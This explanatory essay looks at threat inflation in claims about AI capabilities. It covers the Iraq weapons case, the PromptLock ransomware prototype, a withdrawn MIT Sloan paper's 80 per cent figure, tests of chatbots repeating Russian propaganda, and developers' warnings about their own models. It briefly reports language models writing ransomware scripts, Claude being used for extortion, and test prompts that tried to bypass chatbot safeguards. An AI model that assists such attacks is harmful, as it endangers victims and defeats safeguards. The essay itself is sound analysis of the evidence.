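# Threat inflation and how oversold capability claims distort AI risk assessment

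## What is threat inflation, and how does it differ from an honest mistake?

Threat inflation means presenting a threat as greater than the evidence available at the time supports. Threat deflation, the opposite error, means presenting it as smaller than the evidence supports. Foreign policy scholars developed most of the vocabulary in debates about wars and arms races, but the idea applies to any claim about what an adversary or a machine can do. Both errors matter for artificial intelligence because much of what governments know about AI capabilities comes from interested sources, meaning sources that gain money, contracts, budget or influence if others believe them. These can include security companies, AI developers, defence contractors and government agencies.

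An invented example shows how a claim changes as it is repeated. A company that sells email filters to hospitals finds an advertisement on a criminal forum for an AI tool that "breaks into any hospital network". The company publishes a blog post saying that criminals now have AI built to attack hospitals. A trade magazine reports this as "AI attacks on hospitals have begun". Eight months later, a health ministry analyst who needs a line on AI for the yearly threat assessment cites the magazine and writes that criminal groups are using AI against hospitals. None of them has run the tool or checked that it exists. The assessment's footnotes don't mention the forum seller, the only person in the chain with an obvious reason to lie.

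### Threats, and the steps from claim to harm

A threat combines capability and intent: what somebody can do, and what they want to do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sets this inside a familiar formula from national security work, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. The multiplication matters. A capable and hostile attacker facing a well-defended hospital poses a small risk, and so does a capable one with no interest in hospitals. The same authors want governments to be able to check claims about AI without depending entirely on companies' assurances. (Their own money came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. People who know a subject well usually have some stake in it, and a stake does not make a claim false.)

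Most of the trouble in the hospital story comes from the capability half. A capability claim is a statement that some actor or system can do a given thing, whoever makes it, and such claims sit on a ladder of five steps:

1. **Claimed.** Someone says the thing exists. The forum advertisement gets this far.
2. **Built.** Someone other than the seller has the thing in hand.
3. **Working under test.** It does the job in conditions that somebody set up.
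4. **In use.** An actor is running it against real targets.
5. **Having an effect.** Outcomes differ because of it: more hospitals lose their records than would have otherwise.

Each step needs its own evidence, but the hospital claim went from the first step to the fourth only through changes of verb.

A real case shows a milder slide. In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced the "first known AI-powered ransomware", ransomware being malicious software that locks a victim's files for payment. ESET's researchers had found samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. The program, which they named PromptLock, used an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) to write its attack scripts as it ran. ESET said it had not seen PromptLock in any actual attack, thought it was a proof of concept, and believed that its function for destroying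 data was unfinished. That puts the claim on the second step, fairly labelled. But ESET's press release added that "the threat it represents is very real", and TechRadar promised in the headline of *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* to explain why everyone should worry. The samples turned out to match a university prototype. Doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues had built it to demonstrate that a language model could carry out a whole attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET added a note to its page and maintained that the finding stood. That is literally true, but the word "ransomware" suggests a criminal and a victim, and PromptLock had neither.

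### Judging a claim by its evidence, not by how things turned out

The most careful definition of threat inflation comes from Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of how the Bush administration argued for invading Iraq. Kaufmann separates inflation from "ordinary conservatism", the normal caution of people whose job is to warn, and gives four signs, any one of which is enough:

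- claims beyond the range that disinterested experts would find plausible;
- a steady run of worst-case assertions about matters that have little to do with each other;
- a double standard that lets alarming intelligence pass more easily than reassuring intelligence;
- circular reasoning, as when officials took Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence of hidden weapons and the hidden weapons as evidence of hostility.

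Thrall and Cramer, editors of the 2009 volume *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear*, define it more briefly as an effort by elites to create concern beyond what "disinterested analysis would justify". Both definitions compare the claimed threat with what a person with nothing to gain would have concluded from the evidence available at the time, regardless of whether the threat later proved real.

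These definitions differ on motive. The phrase "effort by elites" makes intention part of the term, and Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, similarly distinguishes deliberate inflation from misperception and from fear that spreads without anyone directing it. Kaufmann's four signs can all be identified from the claims themselves, which is more useful for assessing a source because motives are hard to establish and sincere people often claim more than their evidence supports. Inflation also doesn't require a false statement. Benjamin Friedman, in the Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, gives the example of warning a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches, with stories of skiers buried in the Rockies. Every word may be true, but the warning leaves out the probability of an avalanche on that slope.

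An honest mistake is an estimate that fitted the evidence at the time but turned out to be wrong. Sincerely believing a claim is not enough to make it an honest mistake.

Prewar claims about Iraq's weapons included both threat inflation and honest mistakes. From September 2002 senior officials said that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes suited only to centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Analysts at the Energy and State Departments had already rejected that reading. According to Kaufmann, outside experts and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, pointed out before the war that Iraq's centrifuge programme had abandoned the tubes' alloy before 1991, that the coatings suited rockets and not centrifuges, and that an order of 120,000 tubes was far too large for enrichment. Vice President Cheney was also saying that Iraq would have a bomb "fairly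 soon", while the CIA estimated that producing enough bomb material would take at least four to eight years. These claims were inflated because they went beyond the evidence available in 2002, and they would still have been inflated if a hidden centrifuge hall had been found in 2004.

The belief that Iraq kept chemical and biological weapons is a better candidate for a reasonable estimate that turned out to be too high. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons against Iranians and Kurds and had spent years obstructing inspectors. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose book on intelligence failure is the subject of the Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, judged the agencies' inference "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives". Kaufmann would disagree, since he holds that the information to refute nearly all the administration's claims existed before the war.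 But even by his account, the nuclear claims had the most evidence against them.

The reverse case, a belief that is unreasonable but right, is easier to overlook because nobody investigates it. Anyone who took PromptLock in August 2025 as proof that attackers were already using AI-directed malware was relying on a university experiment. Within months, Google's threat analysts reported malware of this general kind in real operations, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. The belief had turned out to be right, but that did not make the August inference any more reasonable. The prototype would have supported a different claim quite well, namely that attackers would soon copy the idea.

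Jervis argued that the agencies' failure on Iraq was stating their view with too much certainty ("slam dunk" was the phrase of George Tenet, the CIA director). This is a failure of calibration, the match between the probabilities analysts give to claims and how often those claims turn out true. A well-calibrated analyst who rates many different claims "seven in ten" will be right about seven of every ten. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, but a single claim can still be inflated in its confidence alone. "Iraq probably has chemical weapons" and "Iraq certainly has them" describe the same arsenal, but the evidence may have supported only the first. Lin observes in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* (2012) that policymakers tend to find assessments with large uncertainty useless, which gives analysts a reason to leave the uncertainty out.

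### Why it happens

Thrall and Cramer's volume sorts the explanations into four schools of thought, which are realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism. For someone weighing a source, it is more practical to divide them into deliberate strategy, psychology, organisational interest, and the failure of public debate to correct a bad claim. Domestic politics covers deliberate strategy, organisational interest and much of the failure of debate. Constructivism, which studies how shared ideas and language make something count as a danger, helps explain why debate fails. Realism concerns the distribution of power among states, which is more a background condition than the cause of any particular false statement.

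Kaufmann argues that the strategy was deliberate, and that top officials had settled on the war and picked intelligence for its usefulness. A gap between what speakers knew in private and what they said in public would show this, and Kaufmann offers some evidence of one. The CIA looked into a report that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger and told the White House in early 2002 that it was not credible, but President Bush used it in the State of the Union address the following January. Other evidence is weaker. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz later said that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as "the one issue that everyone could agree on", which shows that they chose an argument but not that they disbelieved it. Kaufmann also writes that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies, yet the study's footnotes list the key judgements of the October 2002 National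 Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' formal joint view, among the places where the tubes claim appeared.

If psychology is the cause, the private papers should match the public speeches, and people with nothing to gain should make the same mistake. Political scientists Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney argue that bad news generally weighs more than good news in judgement. Kreps, reviewing the Thrall and Cramer volume in 2011, places Jervis in the psychological camp, along with Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon, whose chapter describes biases that favour hawkish conclusions.

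Iraq comes close to a test of whether an error was honest. Jervis maintained that governments which opposed the invasion, including those of Germany, France and Russia, took much the same view of Iraq's weapons as Washington. If they did, a wish for war cannot explain the belief. A critic replying to Jervis in The New York Review of Books denied that they did, noting that Germany had warned the CIA against trusting "Curveball", the source of reports about Iraqi biological programmes. The warning is evidence that the CIA had cause to doubt one source, but weaker evidence of what Germany believed overall. The critic also argued that the nature and size of the error settle the question, but size does not, because honest analysts who share one false premise can be wrong on every particular. The direction of the errors is better evidence, since a series of unrelated errors that all lean the same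 way is Kaufmann's second sign of threat inflation.

Organisational interests can inflate a threat even when nobody lies or has a psychological bias. Friedman argues that because finding out about foreign missiles or militants is expensive, the public gets most of its information from the agencies that deal with them. A few organisations benefit from a response, while the cost is spread across all taxpayers, few of whom have reason to look into it. If this explanation is right, estimates should vary with whose budget is at stake, and alarm should outlast the danger because the organisations do. Agencies with opposed interests should also correct each other, as when an air force disputes an army's account of the enemy for fear of losing money. A universal human bias would produce none of these patterns. Friedman also suspects that scholars overuse misperception as an explanation, partly because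 it makes them the ones who can fix the problem.

To explain why inflated claims survive scrutiny, Kaufmann turns to the "marketplace of ideas", the theory that open argument in a democracy weeds out bad claims. Kaufmann gives five reasons why it failed over Iraq: officials reframed the issue from containing a regional aggressor to preventing an attack on America; they controlled what intelligence came out; the presidency carried more authority than its critics; the press, independent experts and the opposition did not challenge the claims; and the shock of September 11 made everyone less skeptical. Showing that debate failed requires evidence that the correction was publicly available and that it changed few minds. Kaufmann has evidence of the first, but the case for the second is weaker. Kreps notes that the American public supported a war, preferably with allies, before the administration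 began its campaign, so the campaign had less persuading to do. Ronald Krebs disputed Kaufmann's account in *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005), and he and Jennifer Lobasz later argued that it overrates the influence of the president's public platform and neglects the media's independent role. Kreps also cautions that the Thrall and Cramer volume relies so heavily on Iraq that readers may come to expect inflation more often than it occurs.

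### The opposite error

Threat deflation should be judged by the same tests in reverse: claims below the range that disinterested experts would accept, a run of best-case assumptions on unrelated points, a lower standard for reassuring evidence than for alarming evidence, and circular reasoning (nobody looks for the capability because nobody has reported it). Deflation is a fault in assessing a threat, which is different from a weak response to it. Schweller, in *Unanswered Threats* (2004), uses the term "underbalancing" for states that fail to recognise a danger, choose not to react, or react inadequately. Only the failure to recognise a danger could involve deflation, because a government that sees a threat clearly but decides it lacks the means to act has not understated the threat.

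Sources with a stake in the outcome also understate threats. Friedman mentions exporters who play down a threat because the response would close their market. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, describe a similar case in AI policy: when the US Commerce Department withdrew its rules on AI chip exports in 2025, it stressed the burden on American industry and the strain on diplomacy, but did not address the weapons uses the rules were meant to prevent.

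Sceptics can also be right that a claim lacks evidence but wrong about what the technology can do. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the US Senate's 2023–2024 hearings on AI oversight, fairly complains that industry's visions of the future stood in for evidence. It also repeats a prediction that the technology will never live up to its promises. In 2023 it was sound to object that industry had not shown its claims to be true. But the prediction was itself a claim about capability, with little support even then, and later developments have counted against it.

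### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said that satellite photography alone was worth ten times the cost of the American space programme. "Tonight I know how many missiles the enemy has," he explained, and earlier guesses, including those behind the supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, had been far off. Missiles suit this kind of counting because they are large, stand at a physical site, take years to build, and closely resemble one another.

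Software has none of these properties. Lin argues that the only way to know what a cyber-weapon can do is to take it apart. In 2003 the Slammer worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, even though a faulty random number generator slowed it down. Only someone reading the code could have known that a repaired version would be worse. Inspection helps less with AI models, because nobody can read a model's abilities off billions of trained parameters; testers have to run the model to find out what it can do. Anyone can test a model that is on public sale or free to download, which nobody could do with a Soviet rocket, but outsiders cannot test a model that a company or a state keeps to itself.

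Software can be copied for free, so the number of copies is not a useful measure of capability, and a single leak can give a capability to every group that wants it. Programmers can also change code in days, whereas a tank factory rarely changes its design, so an annual assessment of AI may describe a system that its owner has already replaced. Lin argues that the strength of a cyber-attack depends far more on the skill of the best operators than on their number, and that a small change in the target's set-up can completely alter the result. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar point about AI models, whose performance it calls "uneven and context-dependent". A novice and an expert with good tools can honestly report very different capabilities for the same model.

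Governments respond to this by measuring what they can. Gupta and Reddie trace how computing power became the official proxy for danger, since governments can track chips through ports and data centres but can't track intentions that way. A 2023 executive order set its threshold for oversight at 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training. Such a threshold can catch large models that nobody would use as weapons and miss small ones that are already used that way. Ukraine's military, they report, is deploying models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading data-centre chip. This is evidence of use, the fourth step on the ladder, but it doesn't show how much difference the models make. Their other military example is a Chinese-origin set of images for training a system to pick out radar and missile parts on American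 destroyers, which shows only that someone has built the training material.

Incomplete information also inflates threat estimates, even when nobody is overselling a capability. Lin describes an analyst who doesn't know which weapons the adversary has, and so assumes that it has all of them and that they work at their best and are operated without error. The analyst does know the home side's defences, and so assumes that they will perform as they usually do. If the two sides are evenly matched, this method always makes the adversary look stronger. Lin does not conclude that the danger is small, and accepts that a worst-case reading of an adversary's intentions may be correct.

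Secrecy makes the problem worse. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a lack of public disclosures about AI breakthroughs "should not provide comfort", since a rival would hide anything that gave it an advantage. This is a sound guard against underestimating a threat, because silence is then only weak evidence that the rival has no breakthrough. But a rival with nothing to hide would also be silent. An analyst who treats silence as a sign of a hidden programme is making the circular argument that Kaufmann lists as the fourth sign of threat inflation, because no possible observation could lower the estimate.

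## How do security companies' claims about AI attacks hold up when checked?

Attacks on companies and hospitals leave plenty of evidence, such as malicious files, login records and ransom notes, but most of it ends up with the security companies that victims pay for protection. Much of what the public knows about AI in crime therefore comes from businesses that sell protection against it. Outsiders have been able to check three widely reported claims from 2025. The first came from a paper that MIT's business school withdrew. The second was ESET's announcement of PromptLock, which was a university prototype. The third was a finding that chatbots repeated Russian falsehoods in a third of their answers. Researchers who asked fewer chatbots more neutrally worded questions found such falsehoods in one answer in twenty.

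### From customer data to a president's speech

A security company's figure usually starts with a survey or with telemetry, the records its software sends back from customers' machines. Telemetry covers only the attacks that the product recognises, and only at organisations that buy it. Analysts then write up what is new, because few customers want a report on last year's malware, and the marketing department picks one number for the press release. Reporters choose the most striking releases they receive, and officials who need a statistic for a speech take one from the news. Nearly every choice along the way favours the larger or stranger number, so the result can mislead even if nobody lies.

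In 2009 the antivirus company McAfee published a trillion-dollar figure for cybercrime in a press release announcing a report on data theft. ProPublica later found that the figure did not appear in the report, and a McAfee spokesman said the company had extrapolated it from the report's data. Bloomberg and CNET repeated it without scepticism, according to Techdirt's *The Stats Used To Support Cybercrime 'Threats' Just As Bogus*, and President Obama used it in a 2009 speech. By 2012 the director of the National Security Agency and two senators with a cybersecurity bill before Congress were also quoting it, SecurityWeek (2012) reported. Two academics who had worked on the report criticised the figure. Eugene Spafford of Purdue University told ProPublica he was "kind of appalled", and Ross Anderson of Cambridge called its intellectual quality "below abysmal".

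McAfee later paid a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, to make a better estimate. CSIS (2013) put the annual loss to the American economy at about $100 billion. This figure and the earlier one cover different things, so the gap between them does not measure the original error. McAfee still had an interest in the answer, but this time outside economists had built a model that critics can examine.

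### How one answer becomes ten billion dollars

Surveys of cybercrime losses can be badly wrong even when the people running them are honest. Florêncio and Herley showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that a survey's total depends on a handful of unverified answers, because most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal.

Suppose that in a country of 200 million adults, one in a hundred lost $200 to online fraud last year, for a true total of $400 million. A survey of 1,000 adults should find ten victims, who report losing $2,000 between them. Each respondent represents 200,000 adults, so the survey's estimate is also $400 million. If one other respondent falsely claims to have lost $50,000, that answer adds $10 billion. The estimate is then 26 times the true total, and 96 per cent of it comes from one person.

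Errors in the other direction can't cancel this out, because nobody can report losing less than nothing. Florêncio and Herley suggest comparing the average loss among victims with the median, the loss of the victim in the middle. In the example, the median stays at $200 while the average rises to more than $4,700. In slides on the same work, they treat an average more than three times the median as a sign that very few people account for most of the estimate, and they advise readers to ignore any survey that leaves out the median. Their real-world example is a 2006 survey of about 5,000 people by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC discarded two dubious answers and estimated identity theft losses at $15.6 billion. With those answers included, the estimate would have been about $52 billion.

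They advised admitting that nobody knew how large cybercrime was, and did not conclude that it was small. Public estimates at the time ranged from $560 million to $1 trillion.

Surveys can also overstate how common AI attacks are. As Florêncio and Herley explain, when any event is rare, mistaken reports of it can outnumber true ones. If 1 per cent of companies have encountered AI-written malware, and 5 per cent of the rest wrongly believe they have, a survey will report a rate of about 6 per cent, and about five-sixths of those reports will be wrong. A larger sample would reduce random error but not this bias. Such mistakes are likely with AI attacks because a manager looking at a well-written phishing email cannot reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

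Contractors, like antivirus companies, had a stake in these numbers. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) objected to a "steady drumbeat of alarmist rhetoric" from Washington about cyber catastrophe. In the journal version, Brito and Watkins (2012) pointed to the interests of a military-industrial complex and drew parallels with Iraq before 2003 and the supposed bomber gap of the 1950s. They wanted a better public justification for the spending. A reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, welcomed the debate but rejected their conclusions. Brito and Watkins were right to ask for evidence that the public could check. But a contractor's financial interest only explains why a weak claim might circulate, and doesn't show that the danger is absent. In 2017 the NotPetya malware stopped shipping terminals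 and drug factories far from its original targets in Ukraine.

### Four-fifths of ransomware

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that "threat actors utilizing AI" were behind 80.83 per cent of recorded ransomware events, or 2,272 out of 2,811. Two of its four authors worked at MIT Sloan, the university's business school, and two at Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

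The paper's arithmetic suggests that Siegel and colleagues counted every attack by certain gangs as an AI attack, rather than checking each of the 2,811 attacks for signs of AI. They listed eight gangs that they considered users of AI, with the number of attacks by each, from 815 for LockBit down to 74 for FunkSec. The eight numbers add up to exactly 2,272, which is 80.83% of the 2,811 attacks.

A later table gives yearly attack counts for ten gangs, the same eight plus Play and Medusa. The ten counts for 2024 add up to exactly 2,811, the number reported as "total recorded ransomware events". So the total seems to include only attacks by these ten gangs, and the famous percentage seems to be the eight gangs' share of those attacks.

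Evidence that the eight gangs used AI is thin. The footnotes for four of them cite general advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Those for Cactus and DragonForce cite security companies' pages about particular incidents. Akira's cites an article with a headline saying the gang was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction and not evidence about 2024. Only FunkSec's footnote cites a source whose title is about a gang already using AI, a piece of research by the security company Check Point. FunkSec's 74 attacks make up less than 3 per cent of the total. Elsewhere, Siegel and colleagues gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

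Even a sound list of gangs would have supported only a modest claim, because a gang that uses a chatbot to translate its ransom notes is a "threat actor utilizing AI" even though AI does not drive its attacks. The paper's executive summary nevertheless states that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". According to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, an MIT Sloan blog post then said that 80 per cent of attacks "now use artificial intelligence". In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote on a security trade site, in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, that the statistic "isn't theoretical", and Rosenquist (2025) took it as proof that criminals had adopted AI faster than the industry predicted.

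Specialists who follow ransomware gangs objected. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, complained that the paper claimed without evidence that nearly every major gang used AI, and said the claim was untrue. He also noticed that Emotet, one of the supposedly AI-driven examples, had been defunct for years. Marcus Hutchins, who had found the kill switch that stopped WannaCry, burst out laughing at the title and laughed harder at the methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine reported that MIT Sloan took the paper down and gave the blog post a more neutral title. By then the figure had been in circulation for at least five months, although simple arithmetic on the paper's own tables is enough to refute it.

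### PromptLock after the press release

ESET's claim about PromptLock at least rested on a real file, but ESET misjudged what the file was. The mistake was easy to make because the sample came from VirusTotal, which can show that a program exists but gives little information about who wrote it or why. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, the file was a prototype that doesn't function outside a laboratory.

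Other reports of ESET's claim varied in accuracy. On the day of ESET's press release, Witts (2025) wrote in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* that ESET had uncovered the ransomware "in the wild", a phrase that security people use for malware at work against real victims. That moved the claim up two steps on the ladder. Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, relayed the story from a news site but kept the caveat, describing the ransomware in *PromptLock* as a proof of concept and not a fully deployed strain.

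PromptLock also has an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The machine-written summary in the entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), correctly credits the university and notes that the program caused no harm. But anyone who merely counts entries to show that AI attacks are rising will count this doctoral student's experiment as an attack.

### A third, a sixth or a twentieth

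NewsGuard is a company that rates the reliability of news sites and licenses a catalogue of false claims. In March 2025 it tested whether ten chatbots would repeat 15 false claims from the Pravda network, about 150 websites that recycle Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. For each claim, the testers wrote a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" prompt from someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that 33.55 per cent of the 450 answers repeated the falsehood, 48.22 per cent debunked it and the rest gave no real answer.

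Axios ran *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) as an exclusive on the day Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) published their report. They offered the full version through a web form, and anyone who used it agreed to receive NewsGuard's emails.

The overall percentage does not show how often an ordinary user would get a false answer. It amounts to 151 false answers, and 150 of the prompts were malign. NewsGuard's published examples include ten false answers to neutral or leading questions. The rate for neutral and leading questions was therefore between about 3 per cent, if malign prompts produced all the other false answers, and 50 per cent, if they produced none. NewsGuard also claimed more than its test showed. It wrote that 3.6 million Pravda articles "are now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, but the chatbots had cited 92.

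Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a smaller check that April and published every prompt. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times each from Manchester and Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 of these, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's list, and one shows how much phrasing may matter. NewsGuard had asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of ten chatbots accepted the false premise. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it and requested a yes or no answer.

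Other differences also made NewsGuard's figure higher than the later one. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caution attached, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Their test also came nearly seven weeks later, when chatbots that search the web could have found NewsGuard's own corrections. The two studies differ mostly on what the chatbots did with the material. Their results are much closer on how often the chatbots linked to Pravda articles, which was in 12 per cent of NewsGuard's answers and 8 per cent of the later ones.

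Alyukov and colleagues also doubt NewsGuard's explanation of the results as "grooming", which means deliberately flooding the web with text for AI systems to absorb. All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from narrow questions on matters that mainstream outlets had barely covered, such as a supposed set of 13 American weapons laboratories in Armenia. The three broad questions produced none. The researchers blame "data voids", topics on which searches find little reliable information. But a propagandist who fills such a void on purpose would produce the same pattern, and they concede that they cannot entirely rule this out. Their subtitle attributes the references to "information gaps, not manipulation", which is a firmer conclusion than a study they call preliminary can support. An article in Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, argues sensibly that the two sets of findings don't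 conflict, since propaganda does best where nobody else has written anything.

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a larger test, which Euronews covered in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). Demos tested five models in English, German and French on 50 narratives from a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. About a sixth of the answers served the propaganda in some way, and just over half rejected or debunked it. OpenAI objected that the model tested had since been retired and was never the public ChatGPT. Mistral objected that its raw model lacked the safeguards of its finished product. These objections make the result weaker evidence about people using a current chatbot, but not about developers who build on the raw models.

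| Test | Models | Questions | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | Neutral, leading and malign | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33.55% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 5 | Based on 50 narratives, in three languages | Endorsing the claim, repeating it uncritically or treating it as legitimate debate | 16.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | Neutral, yes or no | Confirming the claim | 5% |

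These rates come from different tests, so averaging them would be meaningless. None of the researchers knew how often real users ask such questions. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies could publish totals from their own records, which would be more informative than another round of tests with invented prompts.

### What the companies see and whom they leave out

Security companies can also make a threat look smaller than it is. In *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2020), Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay compared commercial threat reports with those of independent research centres. Companies wrote mostly about sophisticated attacks on prominent victims. They neglected attacks on civil society groups, which can't afford expensive protection and so seldom become customers. A government that relies on commercial reports will therefore learn much less about spying on small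 human rights groups than about spying on banks. If companies report on AI in the same way, they will tend to miss cheap, AI-assisted fraud against people who don't buy security services.

American regulators have acted against exaggerated claims about AI, mainly claims about what a product can do. In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools, of making false claims about how well they detect weapons and ignore harmless items. Evolv settled, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. In 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, although testing found it was 53 per cent accurate on general content. Investigators can check claims like these by testing the product. It is harder to test the claim that criminals everywhere now use AI, which also helps companies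 sell these kinds of product.

Security companies do see attacks that nobody else sees, and some of their early warnings were right. Google's analysts reported working malware after PromptLock, and criminals were already using Anthropic's Claude. Infosecurity Magazine described one who used it to make tactical decisions during extortion and write tailored ransom demands, and another who used it to develop and distribute several ransomware variants. Those cases are on the fourth step of the ladder, use against real targets. A reader who dismissed the whole subject after PromptLock or the MIT paper would have been wrong within the year. The paper's figure of 80 per cent was unsupported, but that isn't evidence that the true figure is near zero.

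An independent estimate of the true share of attacks that involve AI would have to examine attacks one by one, and AI use is easier to detect in some than in others. Malware that calls a language model while running must contain its instructions to the model, which investigators can find. Code or emails that a criminal wrote with a model's help may show no sign of it. The companies that run the models have the fullest record of that help in their logs, but they also have a stake in how the threat is perceived. Brenner (2026), in *AI Security Risks*, reports that security specialists have disputed some of these companies' warnings.

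## Do AI developers exaggerate the dangers of their own models?

AI developers profit when customers and investors think their models are powerful, and critics suspect that this is why the companies warn about danger. Since 2019, developers have published warnings that outsiders couldn't check, and a few executives have made forecasts without public evidence, which gives the critics some support. But most recent warnings concern hacking, and events in 2026 have supported those warnings more often than they have undermined them.

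### Why a company might warn against its own product

Critics often call AI developers' warnings about their own models "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word, as Belshaw notes in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Vinsel originally used it to accuse critics of credulity. LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, summarised it as work that magnifies a technology's imagined dangers while feeding on its advocates' hype. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, now defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This definition accuses tech executives of manipulation, which is a more serious charge than credulity and needs more evidence.

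Critics who accuse AI developers of exaggerating the dangers of their models argue that warning about a technology also advertises its power. Belshaw cites the writer Cory Doctorow, who says Mark Zuckerberg has been selling investors a "mind-control ray", meaning the overblown claim that Meta can make people buy almost anything. Anyone who denounces the ray as a menace helps persuade investors that it works. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, make the same point about AI's "doomers" and "boosters", who in their view both believe the technology will be autonomous and powerful. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, extend it to protesters, who they think reinforce corporate hype by treating "AI" as a single agent. The argument is especially plausible for hacking, because a model that can find a flaw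 for an attacker can find the same flaw for the software's owner, and a warning about that ability also tells the owner why the model is worth buying.

Critics add that these warnings act as advertising that brings in money. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, writes that whenever AI drops out of the news, somebody from the industry says it will kill everyone, and that "it pays them to have the scare stories out there". The usual evidence is the timing of the warnings. This evidence is weak because AI companies have been raising money almost continuously for years, so nearly any warning will fall close to a funding round.

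The last part of the charge is that frightened legislators may write rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", made this accusation in October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected it, and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman took the company's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid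 Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

California's SB 53, the main law in dispute, doesn't fit Sacks's accusation well. Anthropic endorsed the law, but its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so those duties apply to Anthropic and not to most start-ups. A critic could answer that later laws may cover smaller companies. Sacks also had a stake in the dispute, since venture capitalists tend to gain from lighter rules.

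Even if all of this is true, it shows only that developers have a motive to exaggerate. To show threat inflation, a critic still has to find a claim that went beyond the evidence available at the time.

### What the warnings have cost

Warnings have also brought developers trouble that ordinary advertising would not. The White House responded to Clark's essay with a public attack. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic gave up sales in 2026 by withholding its Mythos model from general release, though a sceptic could see this as a way to build demand for a product that was too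 expensive to run or not yet ready.

These costs make it harder to believe that the warnings are only marketing. They are weaker evidence that the warnings are accurate, because people also make sacrifices for sincere beliefs that are wrong.

### GPT-2

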